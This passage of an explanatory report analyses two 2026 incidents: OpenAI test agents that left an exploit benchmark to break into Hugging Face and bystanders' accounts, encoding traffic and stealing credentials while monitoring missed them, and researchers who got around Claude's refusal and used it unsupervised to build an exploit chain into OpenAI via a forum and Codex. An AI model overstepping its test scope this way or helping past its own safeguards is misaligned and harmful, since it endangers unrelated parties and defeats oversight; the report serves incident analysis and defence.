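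On Monday 13 July Hugging Face locked the agents out and contacted the cloud provider Modal, where the agents had been using a customer's environment as a base. The attack was already fading by then. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on Sunday. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them. Hugging Face could hardly have done that, since the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so it's hard to say how well Hugging Face's defences would have worked against the full group.

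Hugging Face then worked out what had happened. It counted more than 17,000 recorded events in its notice and about 17,600 in the later timeline, including 7,677 on 11 July. Its monitoring had not detected all of these at the time. While shutting the agents out, the security team had recovered some of the agents' own logs from the environment at Modal, which it matched against Hugging Face's records. More than a quarter of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had broken into any of Hugging Face's servers.

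The logs were difficult to read. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decoding it. According to SANS, the logs were also full of agents' monologues and pieces of test code that looked like real malware. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, for the analysis after commercial models refused to help, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

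### Why Hugging Face could not name the attacker

In its notice, Hugging Face correctly identified the intruder as a system of AI agents. It thought someone had built the system on a security research tool, and suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight one with none. The intrusion actually came from a test that had gone wrong at another developer. Hugging Face had assumed that someone chose a model to attack it, and would have had little reason to look for such a test.

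The company reported the attack to law enforcement. Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, says the company called the FBI before hearing from OpenAI.

The agents' route hid where they came from. Much of their traffic reached Hugging Face from the environment at Modal, and they logged in with real users' credentials. They sent commands and collected results through public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face, because they had no servers of their own. A security team can't easily block or trace such traffic because many innocent people use the same sites.

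The agents' tools also gave little indication of who had made them. Investigators often judge an attacker by its best work, assuming that only a skilled and well-funded group could have produced it. In files from the same day, HiddenLayer found both properly constructed encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials. A model can produce good and bad code for anyone who runs it, so the quality of the code is not a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

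Hugging Face had at least one direct clue. It later told OpenAI that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation. It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed the name or whether it recognised it. Even if it did, the name wouldn't have proved who was behind the attack, because an outside attacker could have hijacked a machine at OpenAI, much as the agents had hijacked one belonging to Modal's customer.

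Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could not rule out that a Chinese company or a government was behind the intrusion. That uncertainty could have been dangerous. Schneier says the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI could have identified the attacker much earlier, because its own records contained plain-language descriptions of the attack. On 10 July an agent posted on the message board that it had working credentials for several Hugging Face accounts, but nobody at the company was reading the board. Reuters reports that OpenAI often runs several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the volume of data.

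Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents had first used a message board in May, during training, and some had already tried Hugging Face credentials they found on the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. They took the store offline, removed the agents' access and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

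On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents. It wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had got any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents while investigating a different attack. On 19 July its monitoring picked up unusual activity in its research systems, where agents had taken control of a group of machines. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model and had found keys left behind by the earlier agents. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports this exchange, drawing on a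 talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

A credential of this kind is a long string of random characters, so two companies are very unlikely to find the same one by chance. That made it better evidence than the style of the attack or the address it came from. But neither company could have used it alone. Hugging Face could tell from its logs which credentials the intruder had stolen, but not who the intruder was. OpenAI had logs of which models had been running, their instructions and their reasoning, but nobody there had connected these with the break-in until 20 July. There was also some luck involved, because OpenAI might have taken much longer to look if the agents had left its own systems alone after 13 July.

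OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. Delangue was more critical two weeks after his initial praise. He told Fortune (2026) that a lab could simply analyse its agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring", and said he had asked OpenAI to release redacted records of what its agents did.

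### Other companies' customers

The agents also used systems belonging to people unconnected to the test or to Hugging Face. One of Modal's customers had put a CyberGym application online without requiring a login. The agents took full control of its container (a packaged environment for one program) and worked from there for several days. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that a customer's assets had been hacked. Modal says its own platform was not breached, and OpenAI agrees. This seems right, since a provider can keep its customers separate from one another but can't do much about a customer who puts an application online without a login.

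From 9 to 13 July, agents used a second bystander's account, whose login details were already exposed on the internet, to store stolen credentials and attack tools. The account was with a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no sign of damage to the service beyond that account.

The agents put these people at further risk by handling stolen secrets carelessly. HiddenLayer found that, during the attack, the two public repositories contained working credentials for several services. Anyone who found them could have got into Hugging Face, or one of the other services, without any hacking skill. One database password had no expiry date and would have worked until someone changed it.

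### Test incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed test incidents of its own on 30 July, followed by Meta on 5 August and Google in September. Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing the records of its test runs. The targets of those intrusions may not have been AI developers.

That is about one run in 47,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests alone, and a lab that tests at this scale should expect even rare behaviour to turn up. The comparison is rough, since the two companies' tests differed. Anthropic's review and OpenAI's late discovery also suggest that an intrusion can go unnoticed in a developer's own records.

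An undirected attack can hit anyone whose systems the agent associates with its task. Agents taking a test of AI models had reason to search wherever people keep such tests, their solutions and records of earlier attempts, which led them to Hugging Face and the CyberGym application. Other AI developers hold similar material, so they may be somewhat more exposed to each other's test agents than, say, a bank of the same size. But Anthropic's cases suggest that other organisations are still at risk.

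### How a deliberate attack would differ

The agents wasted effort, much of which someone directing them would have avoided. HiddenLayer found that they had built the same tool for using stolen credentials at least three times, and had guessed file names when they could have requested a list. They used one exploit on six identical copies of a program within six minutes and got the same result each time. Most of what they tried failed. They also lost interest in systems that a thief would have valued. One of the main coordinating agents had hoped that Hugging Face's machines were connected to the test, and seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

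On the other hand, few outsiders could afford to run so many agents for so long. The agents may have succeeded mainly because of this scale, in which case a small team would have done much worse with the same models. Nobody repeated the July intrusion with fewer agents, so this explanation is untested.

The incident is also weak evidence of how well a frontier lab can keep outsiders away from its most valuable files. The agents got deep into OpenAI's research systems, but they started inside them. Hugging Face was attacked from outside, and it missed the attack for most of a weekend even though it was noisy. A person trying to stay hidden would probably have taken far fewer than 17,600 actions, and might have been much harder to notice.

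## 24 to 25 July 2026: researchers use Claude to enter OpenAI

Twelve days after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, three researchers at Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems. Harsh Jaiswal led the work, with Rahul Maini and Mohan Pedhapati, who had built the Chrome exploit in April. The team chose OpenAI deliberately and stopped once they had proved they could reach its code.

Most of the detail comes from the account Hacktron published on 18 September. OpenAI has confirmed the main points about its systems. Its review of what the intruders read adds information missing from Hacktron's account. OpenAI's statements to the press don't cover how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI'daki güvenlik açığı, Claude ile keşfedildi*. In its post, Hacktron invites companies with the same flaw to get in touch, so it has some commercial reason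 to make the attack sound impressive.

### Why the researchers started with a help forum

Hacktron had begun looking for flaws at frontier AI companies a few months earlier. OpenAI has a public forum where customers discuss its products. Another company, Discourse, makes the forum's software and hosts the site, but visitors can sign in with their ChatGPT accounts. After studying how OpenAI's services fit together, the researchers suspected that someone who controlled the forum could use this login to get into other services. To test this, they first had to take control of the forum.

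On 23 July they looked at how Discourse handled uploaded pictures. It normally checked them with a component called FastImage, which couldn't read HEIC and HEIF, two formats that phones often use for photos. Discourse passed those files to ImageMagick, an image conversion program, which used a library called libheif to decode them. A stranger could therefore upload a picture containing any data they chose, and libheif would process it. A decoder follows detailed instructions in each file about sizes and positions, and if it mishandles one, an attacker can sometimes exploit the mistake before anyone looks at the picture.

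### From a picture to control of the forum

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to check the installed version of libheif for security problems. The model found missing fixes, including one for a serious memory flaw. Libheif's developers had corrected that flaw the year before without labelling it a security issue.

When libheif decodes a picture, it sets aside a block of memory to hold the result. A malformed file could make it write past the end of that block, an error called a heap buffer overflow. This overflow let an attacker read and change memory outside the block. Reading that memory can show where the program keeps its code and data.

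On 24 July Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked when the researchers turned off the random shuffling of memory. On a real Discourse server the shuffling is on, so an exploit has to find the program's code and data afresh each time. In several more sessions with the shuffling on, Opus 4.8 never produced a reliable exploit.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. In a new session, it produced a working exploit for the researchers' Mac within three hours. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports that a working hack took three hours, but this exploit could not yet be used against OpenAI because the Mac had a different type of processor from Discourse's servers. Discourse also used a different memory allocator, the component that decides where each block of memory goes, so different data would probably lie next to the overflowing block. The researchers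 asked Opus 5 to adapt the exploit, and by six the next morning it worked on their own copy of Discourse.

The researchers then set Claude to work on their own forum on Discourse's hosting service, which was much more like OpenAI's. After getting around an initial refusal, they left the model unsupervised. When they checked again at ten, it had taken control of the server and read a harmless system file to prove it. The team ran the resulting program against OpenAI's forum and got administrator access there as well.

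### From the forum to staff accounts

The forum's server handled the tokens of people who had signed in with their OpenAI accounts. A forum needs such a token to identify a visitor, and perhaps to read a name and an email address. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* explains that OpenAI's tokens also gave access to the visitor's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. If the login had worked as it should, the researchers would have controlled little more than a public discussion site. Instead, an intruder could copy these tokens from the forum without the owner having to click on anything.

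Customers were exposed as well as staff. Hacktron says anyone who signed in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts in this way. Pedhapati told CBS News that the access extended to users' chats.

Sources disagree about what was at fault in this step. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* blames the forum's handling of logins, which it says did not keep users' sessions separate from OpenAI's other services. Hacktron blames OpenAI's single sign-on and says the forum was only one place to exploit it. OpenAI's statement supports Hacktron's account. CNA reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters the company had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens", which would have made little sense if the tokens had worked only on the forum.

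### From a staff account to the code

Hacktron says it compromised several employees' accounts but describes using only one. That account's owner had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation, so the stolen token gave access to an agent that already had permission to work on the company's code.

The researchers probably didn't need much luck to find such an account. OpenAI says more than 92% of its technical staff use Codex, and Codex reviews every internal pull request (a proposed code change that others can examine before accepting it). Some of those staff may never have signed in to the forum, but an engineer who had was quite likely to have a Codex account with access to company code.

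How much code such an account can reach depends on how the company stores it. Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a monorepo, a single large repository, does not isolate projects from one another as separate repositories do. An agent can do more when it can see how a company's software fits together, which is a good reason to give it broad and lasting access. But OpenAI staff had already complained internally about how much a person could see in the shared repository, and the connection to Codex extended that access to anyone with a valid token.

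The researchers asked the employee's Codex in writing to open a pull request. The pull request proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, and nobody accepted it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. It was number 1,186,742 in the repository, so it would hardly have stood out.

### What the researchers could and could not do

The pull request showed that the researchers could propose a change. They didn't test whether they could have got one into OpenAI's software, which depends on who has to approve it and whether the stolen account could have given that approval. Some reports overstate what the pull request proved. TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude* says that the researchers had "full repo access", and C5N says that they could modify a file.

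The researchers say they neither read nor downloaded internal code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. Both statements can be true, because Codex has to look at a repository to prepare a change to it and may have read things that no researcher saw. But a record of a code change normally includes the lines that changed, so a little internal code may well have passed through Codex.

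OpenAI is better placed to know because it can check its own records. But it has a reason to describe the damage as small, and so does Hacktron, which wants clients to trust it. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked their accounts. Still, the accounts largely agree, and nothing suggests that the researchers took anything of value.

The Indian Express, citing Wall Street Journal interviews with people familiar with OpenAI's systems, reports that the repository holds important software and algorithmic material. It apparently holds no model weights, so a thief could have taken research know-how from it but probably not a finished model.

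It is less certain that the researchers could have reached Slack and email. Tom's Hardware writes that the employee's account was linked to both. Hacktron's post says only that people can connect such services to ChatGPT and Codex, and that the possible reach was therefore huge. The researchers didn't try to read anyone's messages. An intruder who did could have used only the services each employee had connected, but with several accounts available, at least one would probably have given access to internal messages.

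### The timeline

Hacktron gives the times of the main events of 25 July in UTC. It gives no time zone for the night before, but those times fit the other events if they are in Indian time (UTC+5:30). The table converts them to UTC on that assumption.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers study the forum's image handling |
| 24 July | Opus 4.8 writes an exploit that works only with memory shuffling off; Anthropic releases Opus 5 |
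| 25 July, by about 00:30 | Opus 5's exploit works on the researchers' own copy of Discourse |
| By about 04:30 | Opus 5 takes control of the researchers' own hosted forum |
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of OpenAI's forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report their findings to OpenAI |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, open the pull request and stop testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

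Hacktron says it went from discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours, and the timeline supports this. Even if work began at the start of 23 July in India, it ended about 69 hours later. The 72 hours exclude any time the team had already spent learning how OpenAI's login worked, and that knowledge may have been the hardest part to replace.

The researchers reported the problem before they entered the employee's account. Tom's Hardware wrote that they stopped as soon as they gained access and then made their report, but Hacktron's timeline shows at least three and a half hours between the first report and the pull request. The tokens still worked during that time. The researchers added the pull request to their report as proof of the impact and also alerted people they knew at OpenAI.

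OpenAI fixed the flaw about 14 hours after the first report, which is fast for a change to a login system that many services share. The fix came about 17 hours after the takeover of the forum. An intruder who knew what to steal could have taken a lot in that time, and one who didn't report the flaw could have continued until somebody noticed. Hacktron isn't aware of OpenAI detecting the intrusion on its own.

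The flaw in the forum itself took a little longer to fix. Discourse received the report on Saturday 25 July and had a patch ready by Monday 27 July. A notice on OpenAI's forum dated that Monday says the forum is back. OpenAI appears to have taken the site offline for some or all of the weekend, although the listing gives no reason.

OpenAI paid the team $6,500. The company says it paid for the fault in its own login, and that its bug bounty had excluded tests of the forum.

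### What the people did and what the models did

The researchers set the attack's direction. They chose OpenAI, saw that a help forum might lead to something more valuable, and targeted an image library rather than the forum software itself. They also noticed the unusual route that phone photos took through the server. By the time Claude began work, they had narrowed the broad question of how to get into OpenAI to one about a single piece of software.

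Claude did most of the technical work on that narrow question. It found the missing fixes, wrote the exploit and adapted it to two further environments, one of them without supervision. Hacktron estimates that the forum and OpenAI intrusion took a few days of agent time and a few hours of human time. Writing a reliable exploit for a memory flaw is slow, specialised work, and Pedhapati told CBS News that the job would have taken two to three months without Claude. Nobody can check his estimate, but he had the experience to make a reasonable one.

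It's less clear whether the researchers or Claude carried out the steps after the forum. Tom's Hardware says the researchers did them by hand. That is plausible, since using a stolen token and typing a request to Codex takes little effort once someone knows the token will work. Hacktron's remarks about models helping with later steps are about its wider campaign, not the OpenAI intrusion specifically.

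OpenAI's own models were also involved. Codex opened the pull request, and the Indian Express, citing the Guardian, reports that the team used GPT-5.6 Sol extensively after the early work on the exploit. Hacktron's post mentions GPT-5.6 Sol only in connection with the wider campaign, so the newspapers may have merged that campaign with the July intrusion. If so, "an attack with a rival's model" accurately describes the forum break-in, but not quite the last step.

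Pedhapati described the team to the Wall Street Journal as "just three guys with Claude and Codex subscriptions", but they were experienced security researchers. According to DNA India's *OpenAI Hacked?*, Jaiswal has more than ten years' experience of finding vulnerabilities, including some at Apple, PayPal and GitHub. He and Pedhapati had both worked at Cure53, a security testing firm, and Maini had worked for several companies that run or staff bug bounties. The intrusion is good evidence of what a model adds to a small expert team. Three beginners with the same subscriptions would probably have pointed Claude at the forum software or OpenAI's main website, and might have made no progress.

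Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on model usage across its whole two-month campaign, which also investigated libheif in Slack, GitHub Enterprise and several widely used tools for building websites. DNA India wrongly attributes that sum to the OpenAI test alone, as does a social media post reproduced by The Indian Express, which says the researchers hacked OpenAI in two days for that amount. Hacktron gives no separate figure for OpenAI, but model usage there presumably cost well below $3,000. OpenAI's award was more than twice the campaign's total model costs.

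### Which version of Claude they used

News reports differ on whether the researchers had a version of Claude that other customers couldn't get. TechRadar, citing the Wall Street Journal, says they used a "special version" available to qualified security practitioners. Tom's Hardware also describes an authorised version with some restrictions on cyber work relaxed. Some versions of Hacktron's story mention only "Claude", leaving readers to assume that it was the ordinary product.

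Cumhuriyet reports that the special version was of Opus 4.8 and that it failed before Anthropic released Opus 5. So the researchers do seem to have had vetted access to the older model, which found the flaw but couldn't finish the exploit.

It's harder to say which version of Opus 5 they had. They started using it within hours of its release. Their vetted access may have carried over at once, or they may have used the public model. Claude's refusal to attack a remote server fits the public model somewhat better, but it isn't conclusive, because a provider may keep some restrictions even for vetted customers. Pedhapati's reference to subscriptions isn't conclusive either, because a vetted customer can also have a subscription.

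CNA notes that the researchers did not use the restricted Claude Mythos, so the successful exploit came from a model that Anthropic considered suitable for much wider release. It is unclear whether any other subscriber could have got the same help from that model on 25 July.

### What one success shows about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Hacktron presents the episode as evidence that each new model is more capable than the last. The two models' results differed sharply, but the comparison is based on only one flaw and one success.

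Luck is a possible explanation but not a very good one. A model can fail at a task in one session and succeed in the next, because it tries different things each time. Hacktron doesn't say how many sessions Opus 4.8 had. If there were four, and both models had the same chance of success in any session, then four failures followed by a success would be most likely if that chance were one in five. Even then, it would happen only about 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2).

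That sum assumes that only the model and chance differed between the sessions, but the team had also learned more. By the evening of 24 July the researchers knew that the flaw was exploitable, had an exploit that worked with the shuffling off, and had watched several attempts to improve it fail. Hacktron says it started a new session for Opus 5, but does not say whether it gave the model any of this earlier work or used it to write better instructions. Opus 5 also began on a Mac, whereas Opus 4.8's reported failures were against Discourse's default set-up. Starting on an easier system may have helped, although Opus 5 later solved the Discourse version too.

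If the researchers had vetted access only to Opus 4.8, Opus 5 achieved more than the older model despite tighter restrictions, which would make its success more impressive. But it is unclear which version of Opus 5 they used.

A fair comparison would give both models the same material, target and budget, and run each many times. It would also use more than one flaw, since a model may happen to be good at a particular kind. ExploitGym comes closer to this because it covers many flaws. Willison noted that Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6. Newer models are therefore not always better at writing exploits, and a team that tried only one flaw could easily have ranked the models wrongly.

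Opus 5 was probably better than Opus 4.8 at this kind of work. Models' exploit-writing scores rose quickly during 2026, and Hacktron's experience fits that trend. But that experience can't show how much better Opus 5 was, or whether Opus 4.8 would have succeeded with another day and a better starting point. If Opus 4.8 would have succeeded, the release of Opus 5 only brought the intrusion forward by a few days.

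The case is much stronger evidence that such an attack is possible. One success is enough, without a comparison group, to show that three skilled people with a commercial model could reach a frontier lab's code within three days. It doesn't show how often similar attempts fail, because teams that fail have little reason to publish.

Hacktron reports a second jump in its wider campaign, from Opus 5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference appeared when the team knew only that a target system had the flaw. The same doubts apply, because Hacktron doesn't say whether it ran both models on the same targets, and a team that keeps exploiting one flaw at different companies will get better at it whichever model it uses.

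## How a breach can follow when each party keeps to its role

Seven parties played some part in the OpenAI intrusion: libheif's developers, the Debian project, Discourse, OpenAI, the employee who had connected Codex to GitHub, Anthropic, and the researchers at Hacktron. Many of them had nothing to do with one another, and libheif's developers had probably never thought about OpenAI's code repository. This can make it seem that everyone did their job properly and that the problem was how the jobs fitted together.

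That is partly true, but some of them deserve more blame than it implies. How much blame libheif's developers, Debian and Discourse deserve depends on what they could have known in July 2026, and the sources disagree about that.

### When the flaw got its fix

According to Hacktron, libheif's developers changed the faulty code in 2025 without describing the change as a security fix, and the flaw received no CVE number. Security teams and their scanning tools use these numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, to decide what needs updating. Debian, a free version of Linux that many servers run, depends on such labels more than most because its volunteers have to choose which fixes to apply to older versions of software. TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) repeats Hacktron's account.

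Hacktron's own list of its discoveries, *Security Advisories*, doesn't match this. It links the hole in Discourse to CVE-2026-32882 and credits someone called Hikai with finding the underlying flaw. The record for that number, as reproduced by GCVE (2026), dates from 19 May 2026 and gives libheif 1.22.0 as the fixed version. The entry in the US government's database, NIST's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026), has the same date. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, compared Hacktron's post with the advisories and concluded that the fix had been public since May. If he is right, Hacktron's researchers began to study the forum 65 days after the flaw received its CVE number.

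The dates may be consistent, because a developer can change code in one year and release the change in the next, and someone can ask for a CVE number even later. iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* describes a similar delay in Brotli, Google's compression library. A Google engineer fixed a serious flaw in February 2026 but described the change only as a way to "detect and report invalid stream earlier". The fix didn't appear in an official version until October.

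What the flaw does is harder to reconcile with Hacktron's description. CVE-2026-32882 lets an attacker read memory just past the end of a block, but Hacktron says its flaw also allowed writing, which is usually what an attacker needs to take control of a program. So the researchers probably used another flaw, with or without this one. There were several candidates. Debian's *DSA-6417-1*, an update issued in August, fixes twelve libheif flaws, and Debian's *libheif* describes at least three of them as allowing writes. Libheif's developers had also fixed an earlier mistake in the function affected by CVE-2026-32882, but that mistake has a CVE number from 2025, so it doesn't fit Hacktron's description either.

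Perhaps Hacktron exploited a flaw that was never given an identifier, and Discourse's advisory cited the published identifier that seemed closest. Nobody has confirmed this. Which flaw it was may not matter much for judging the parties, because version 1.22.0 would have included the fix either way. That version was available by late May, and OpenAI's forum didn't have it in late July.

### What Debian and Discourse shipped

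Discourse distributes its software as a Docker image, a package containing the program and the operating-system files it needs. In July the image contained libheif 1.19.7. Debian 12's standard version is 1.15.1, but Debian also offers 1.19.7 through "backports", an optional collection of newer versions of programs repackaged for the older release. Hacktron and Cornelißen both treat 1.19.7 as the version that came with Debian 12.

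Somebody at Discourse probably chose the newer package, perhaps because it handled phone photos better. That choice mattered because Debian's August update covered only Debian 13, which had been shipping the vulnerable version 1.19.8. The optional package for Debian 12 was still at 1.19.7 in late November. If Discourse had waited for Debian to replace it, the forum would have stayed vulnerable for at least another four months.

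The standard package would have been no safer. Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* also lists it as vulnerable, and in November Debian counted 67 open security issues in Debian 12's libheif.

Other versions of Linux got their fixes months apart. Ubuntu, which is based on Debian, issued a security notice, *USN-8454-1* (2026), on 18 June, five weeks before Hacktron looked at the forum. Another notice, *USN-8479-1* (2026), followed on 29 June with a fix for a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. Debian fixed that flaw in August. The maintainers of an add-on collection for Red Hat's version of Linux took until 3 October, according to Buissart's *Bug 2506573* (2026).

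| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Libheif's developers change the faulty code without a security label, according to Hacktron |
| 16 March 2026 | Someone reserves the number CVE-2026-32882 |
| 19 May | The CVE record appears, with 1.22.0 as the fixed version |
| 18 June | Ubuntu updates libheif |
| 23 July | Hacktron's researchers learn that Discourse's copy lacks certain fixes |
| 27–28 July | Discourse has a fix ready and publishes an advisory |
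| 8 August | Debian updates libheif in Debian 13 but not in Debian 12 |

### Libheif's authors and Debian

Libheif's developers give their work away, and they owed OpenAI very little. They fixed the flaw, which was the main thing anyone could ask of them. If Hacktron is right about the missing label, they left out something useful, but developers often don't know whether an attacker could exploit a bug they have seen only as a crash.

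Some developers also leave security fixes unlabelled on purpose, so as not to point attackers to a flaw before users have updated. That reasoning is weaker now that a model can read every change to a program, labelled or not. Claude Opus 4.8 found the missing libheif fixes by examining the installed package, and in April Claude had built a Chrome exploit from Google's record of a fix. Debian's volunteers can't read every change, so leaving off the label now probably hides a flaw from them more effectively than from an attacker.

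Debian knew about the May batch. A bug report listed eight of the flaws, including CVE-2026-32882, and warned that nobody had assessed the older versions one by one. But the published scores gave the volunteers little reason to hurry. GCVE lists CVE-2026-32882 with a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and a "partial" technical impact. As late as September, a widely used forecasting system put the chance that attackers would soon exploit the flaw at about 0.3%. However, by 20 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted that a demonstration exploit existed.

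Installing the new version quickly was also risky. Hacktron later found a critical flaw that affects libheif from 1.22.0 to 1.23.1. A company that moved to 1.22.0 in May would have fixed the old flaws but introduced this one, which Debian's older versions didn't have. This is roughly why Debian prefers to copy individual fixes into old versions. Debian was slower than Ubuntu and left Debian 12 unfixed for a long time, but that was within the ordinary range for a volunteer project.

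### Discourse

Discourse had more control than Debian over what ran on the forum, because it chose the contents of the image and ran the servers. After receiving Hacktron's report, it prepared a fix 12 days before Debian's update. It could presumably have moved as fast in May if someone there had known of the problem.

Cornelißen offers a good explanation of why nobody did. Discourse's developers keep a list of the dependencies they use directly, and libheif wasn't on it because it came in with ImageMagick and the underlying Debian files. A scan of that list would have missed libheif's published flaws. A scan of the whole image should have found them, though probably among many others. Hacktron also warns that customers who run Discourse on their own servers may keep the old image, and so the old libheif, if they update through the program's web page.

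Discourse is more open to criticism for decoding strangers' files without a sandbox. It added one immediately after the report, so no technical obstacle had stood in the way. The danger was also well known. *HEIF Heist*, Hacktron's page on its wider study of the library, cites several earlier attacks through image-processing software, including ImageTragick, which exploited ImageMagick itself. The study found many other companies making the same omission, but a company that hosts forums where thousands of strangers can upload pictures should probably have done better.

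### OpenAI and its employee

OpenAI made a more serious error by giving the forum tokens that had too much power. OpenAI could reasonably trust Discourse to run a forum, but the tokens also required it to trust Discourse with OpenAI engineers' accounts, which was unnecessary.

Only OpenAI could have corrected this, because only it knew both how its login worked and what its staff's accounts could reach. Discourse could see the tokens but had no reason to test what they did elsewhere, and employees who signed in couldn't see the tokens' permissions. OpenAI's fix took 14 hours and, according to its spokesperson in CNA, consisted of narrowing the tokens' permissions and revoking the affected tokens and sessions. This suggests the problem was fairly easy to correct once somebody saw the need.

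Perhaps nobody at OpenAI decided to give the forum so much access. The forum's tokens may have become dangerous only when OpenAI added Codex and connectors to the accounts those tokens opened. If so, each team may have made a sensible change to its own product, but somebody still needed to check the login again, and apparently nobody did.

The employee has the strongest claim to have done nothing wrong. They used their company login to sign in to the company's forum and connected the company's coding agent to its code, as OpenAI wanted its engineers to do. They didn't open a strange attachment or approve a suspicious request.

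### Anthropic and the researchers

Anthropic didn't choose the target and couldn't have known about OpenAI's tokens. Its safeguards failed when the researchers got around the model's refusal, but as far as anyone knows, the researchers meant no harm.

Whether the researchers kept to their role is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes them as operating under OpenAI's bug bounty programme. But in a comment included in Hacktron's post, OpenAI says the programme "explicitly excluded" tests against the forum, and Hacktron doesn't contest this there. On the available evidence, the researchers broke into a system that the programme's rules excluded.

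OpenAI had a decent reason for the exclusion, since the servers belonged to Discourse and one company can't properly invite strangers to attack another's machines. Discourse has its own reporting programme and accepted Hacktron's report, although that doesn't mean it had permitted the test. A researcher could test OpenAI's login under OpenAI's rules, and could presumably look for flaws in the forum software under Discourse's. But the division left a gap, because finding out what an intruder could do to OpenAI's accounts from a compromised forum required going from one company's system into the other's. The exclusion therefore kept careful researchers from testing a route that an attacker might have taken.

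Still, Hacktron could have done less. Its researchers had already taken control of a Discourse-hosted forum of their own, which was enough to prove the flaw to Discourse. Once inside OpenAI's forum, they could have signed in with their own account and shown that its token gave access to that account's Codex. Instead they entered an employee's account, after they had sent their first report. The argument for doing so is that companies sometimes give little weight to predicted harm, and a pull request in the internal repository is hard to ignore. OpenAI doesn't seem to hold it against Hacktron, which now advertises a partnership with the company to look for flaws in its systems.

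### The claim that survives

OpenAI made a design error, the researchers went outside the rules of the programme that paid them, and Discourse had neglected a known danger.

The intrusion depended on several weaknesses that belonged to different organisations. Most of these weaknesses were ordinary, no organisation could see the whole route, and most of the people involved were doing roughly what their roles required. This doesn't make the organisations equally responsible. Updating libheif would have closed only this route, whereas limiting the tokens would have made every service that shared the login much less useful to an attacker.

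Because nearly every breach has several causes, each organisation can review its own part honestly and find nothing alarming. Severity ratings show how this happens. Docker's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c* reproduces an advisory for sharp, an image tool that includes libheif. Two of the libheif flaws had a "critical" rating, but sharp's developers rated the danger only "high" because sharp has no networking features. Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, uses sharp to process pictures, and it does have networking features. Averlon's *GHSA-2xp9-vwfh-vxw4* gives the resulting flaw in Next.js a score of 9.5 out of 10. Sharp's developers were right about sharp, but they couldn't rate the danger of every product that someone might build with it. Similarly, nobody could have looked up a rating for a forum whose login also opened the accounts of OpenAI's programmers.

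The remote Linux attack that Anthropic published in October may be a purer example. It exploits a kernel flaw, but only on servers that accept multipath TCP connections, which can use several networks at once. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Debian enables this feature by default, and programs written in recent versions of Go accept such connections by default wherever the system allows it. Both defaults are reasonable, and so is running a Go program on Debian. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that could be reached this way, and many of their owners had probably never decided whether to accept multipath TCP connections.

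### How well theories of accidents fit

Accident researchers have made similar claims for decades. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems, such as nuclear power stations, will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts affect one another in unexpected ways and trouble spreads faster than people can step in. The route from a phone photo to a company's source code was unexpected, but the trouble didn't spread especially fast. More than seven hours passed between the takeover of the forum and the pull request, long enough for somebody to intervene if anyone had noticed. Using Perrow's theory here could also excuse too much. The dangerous permissions weren't inevitable, since OpenAI removed them in an afternoon and an evening.

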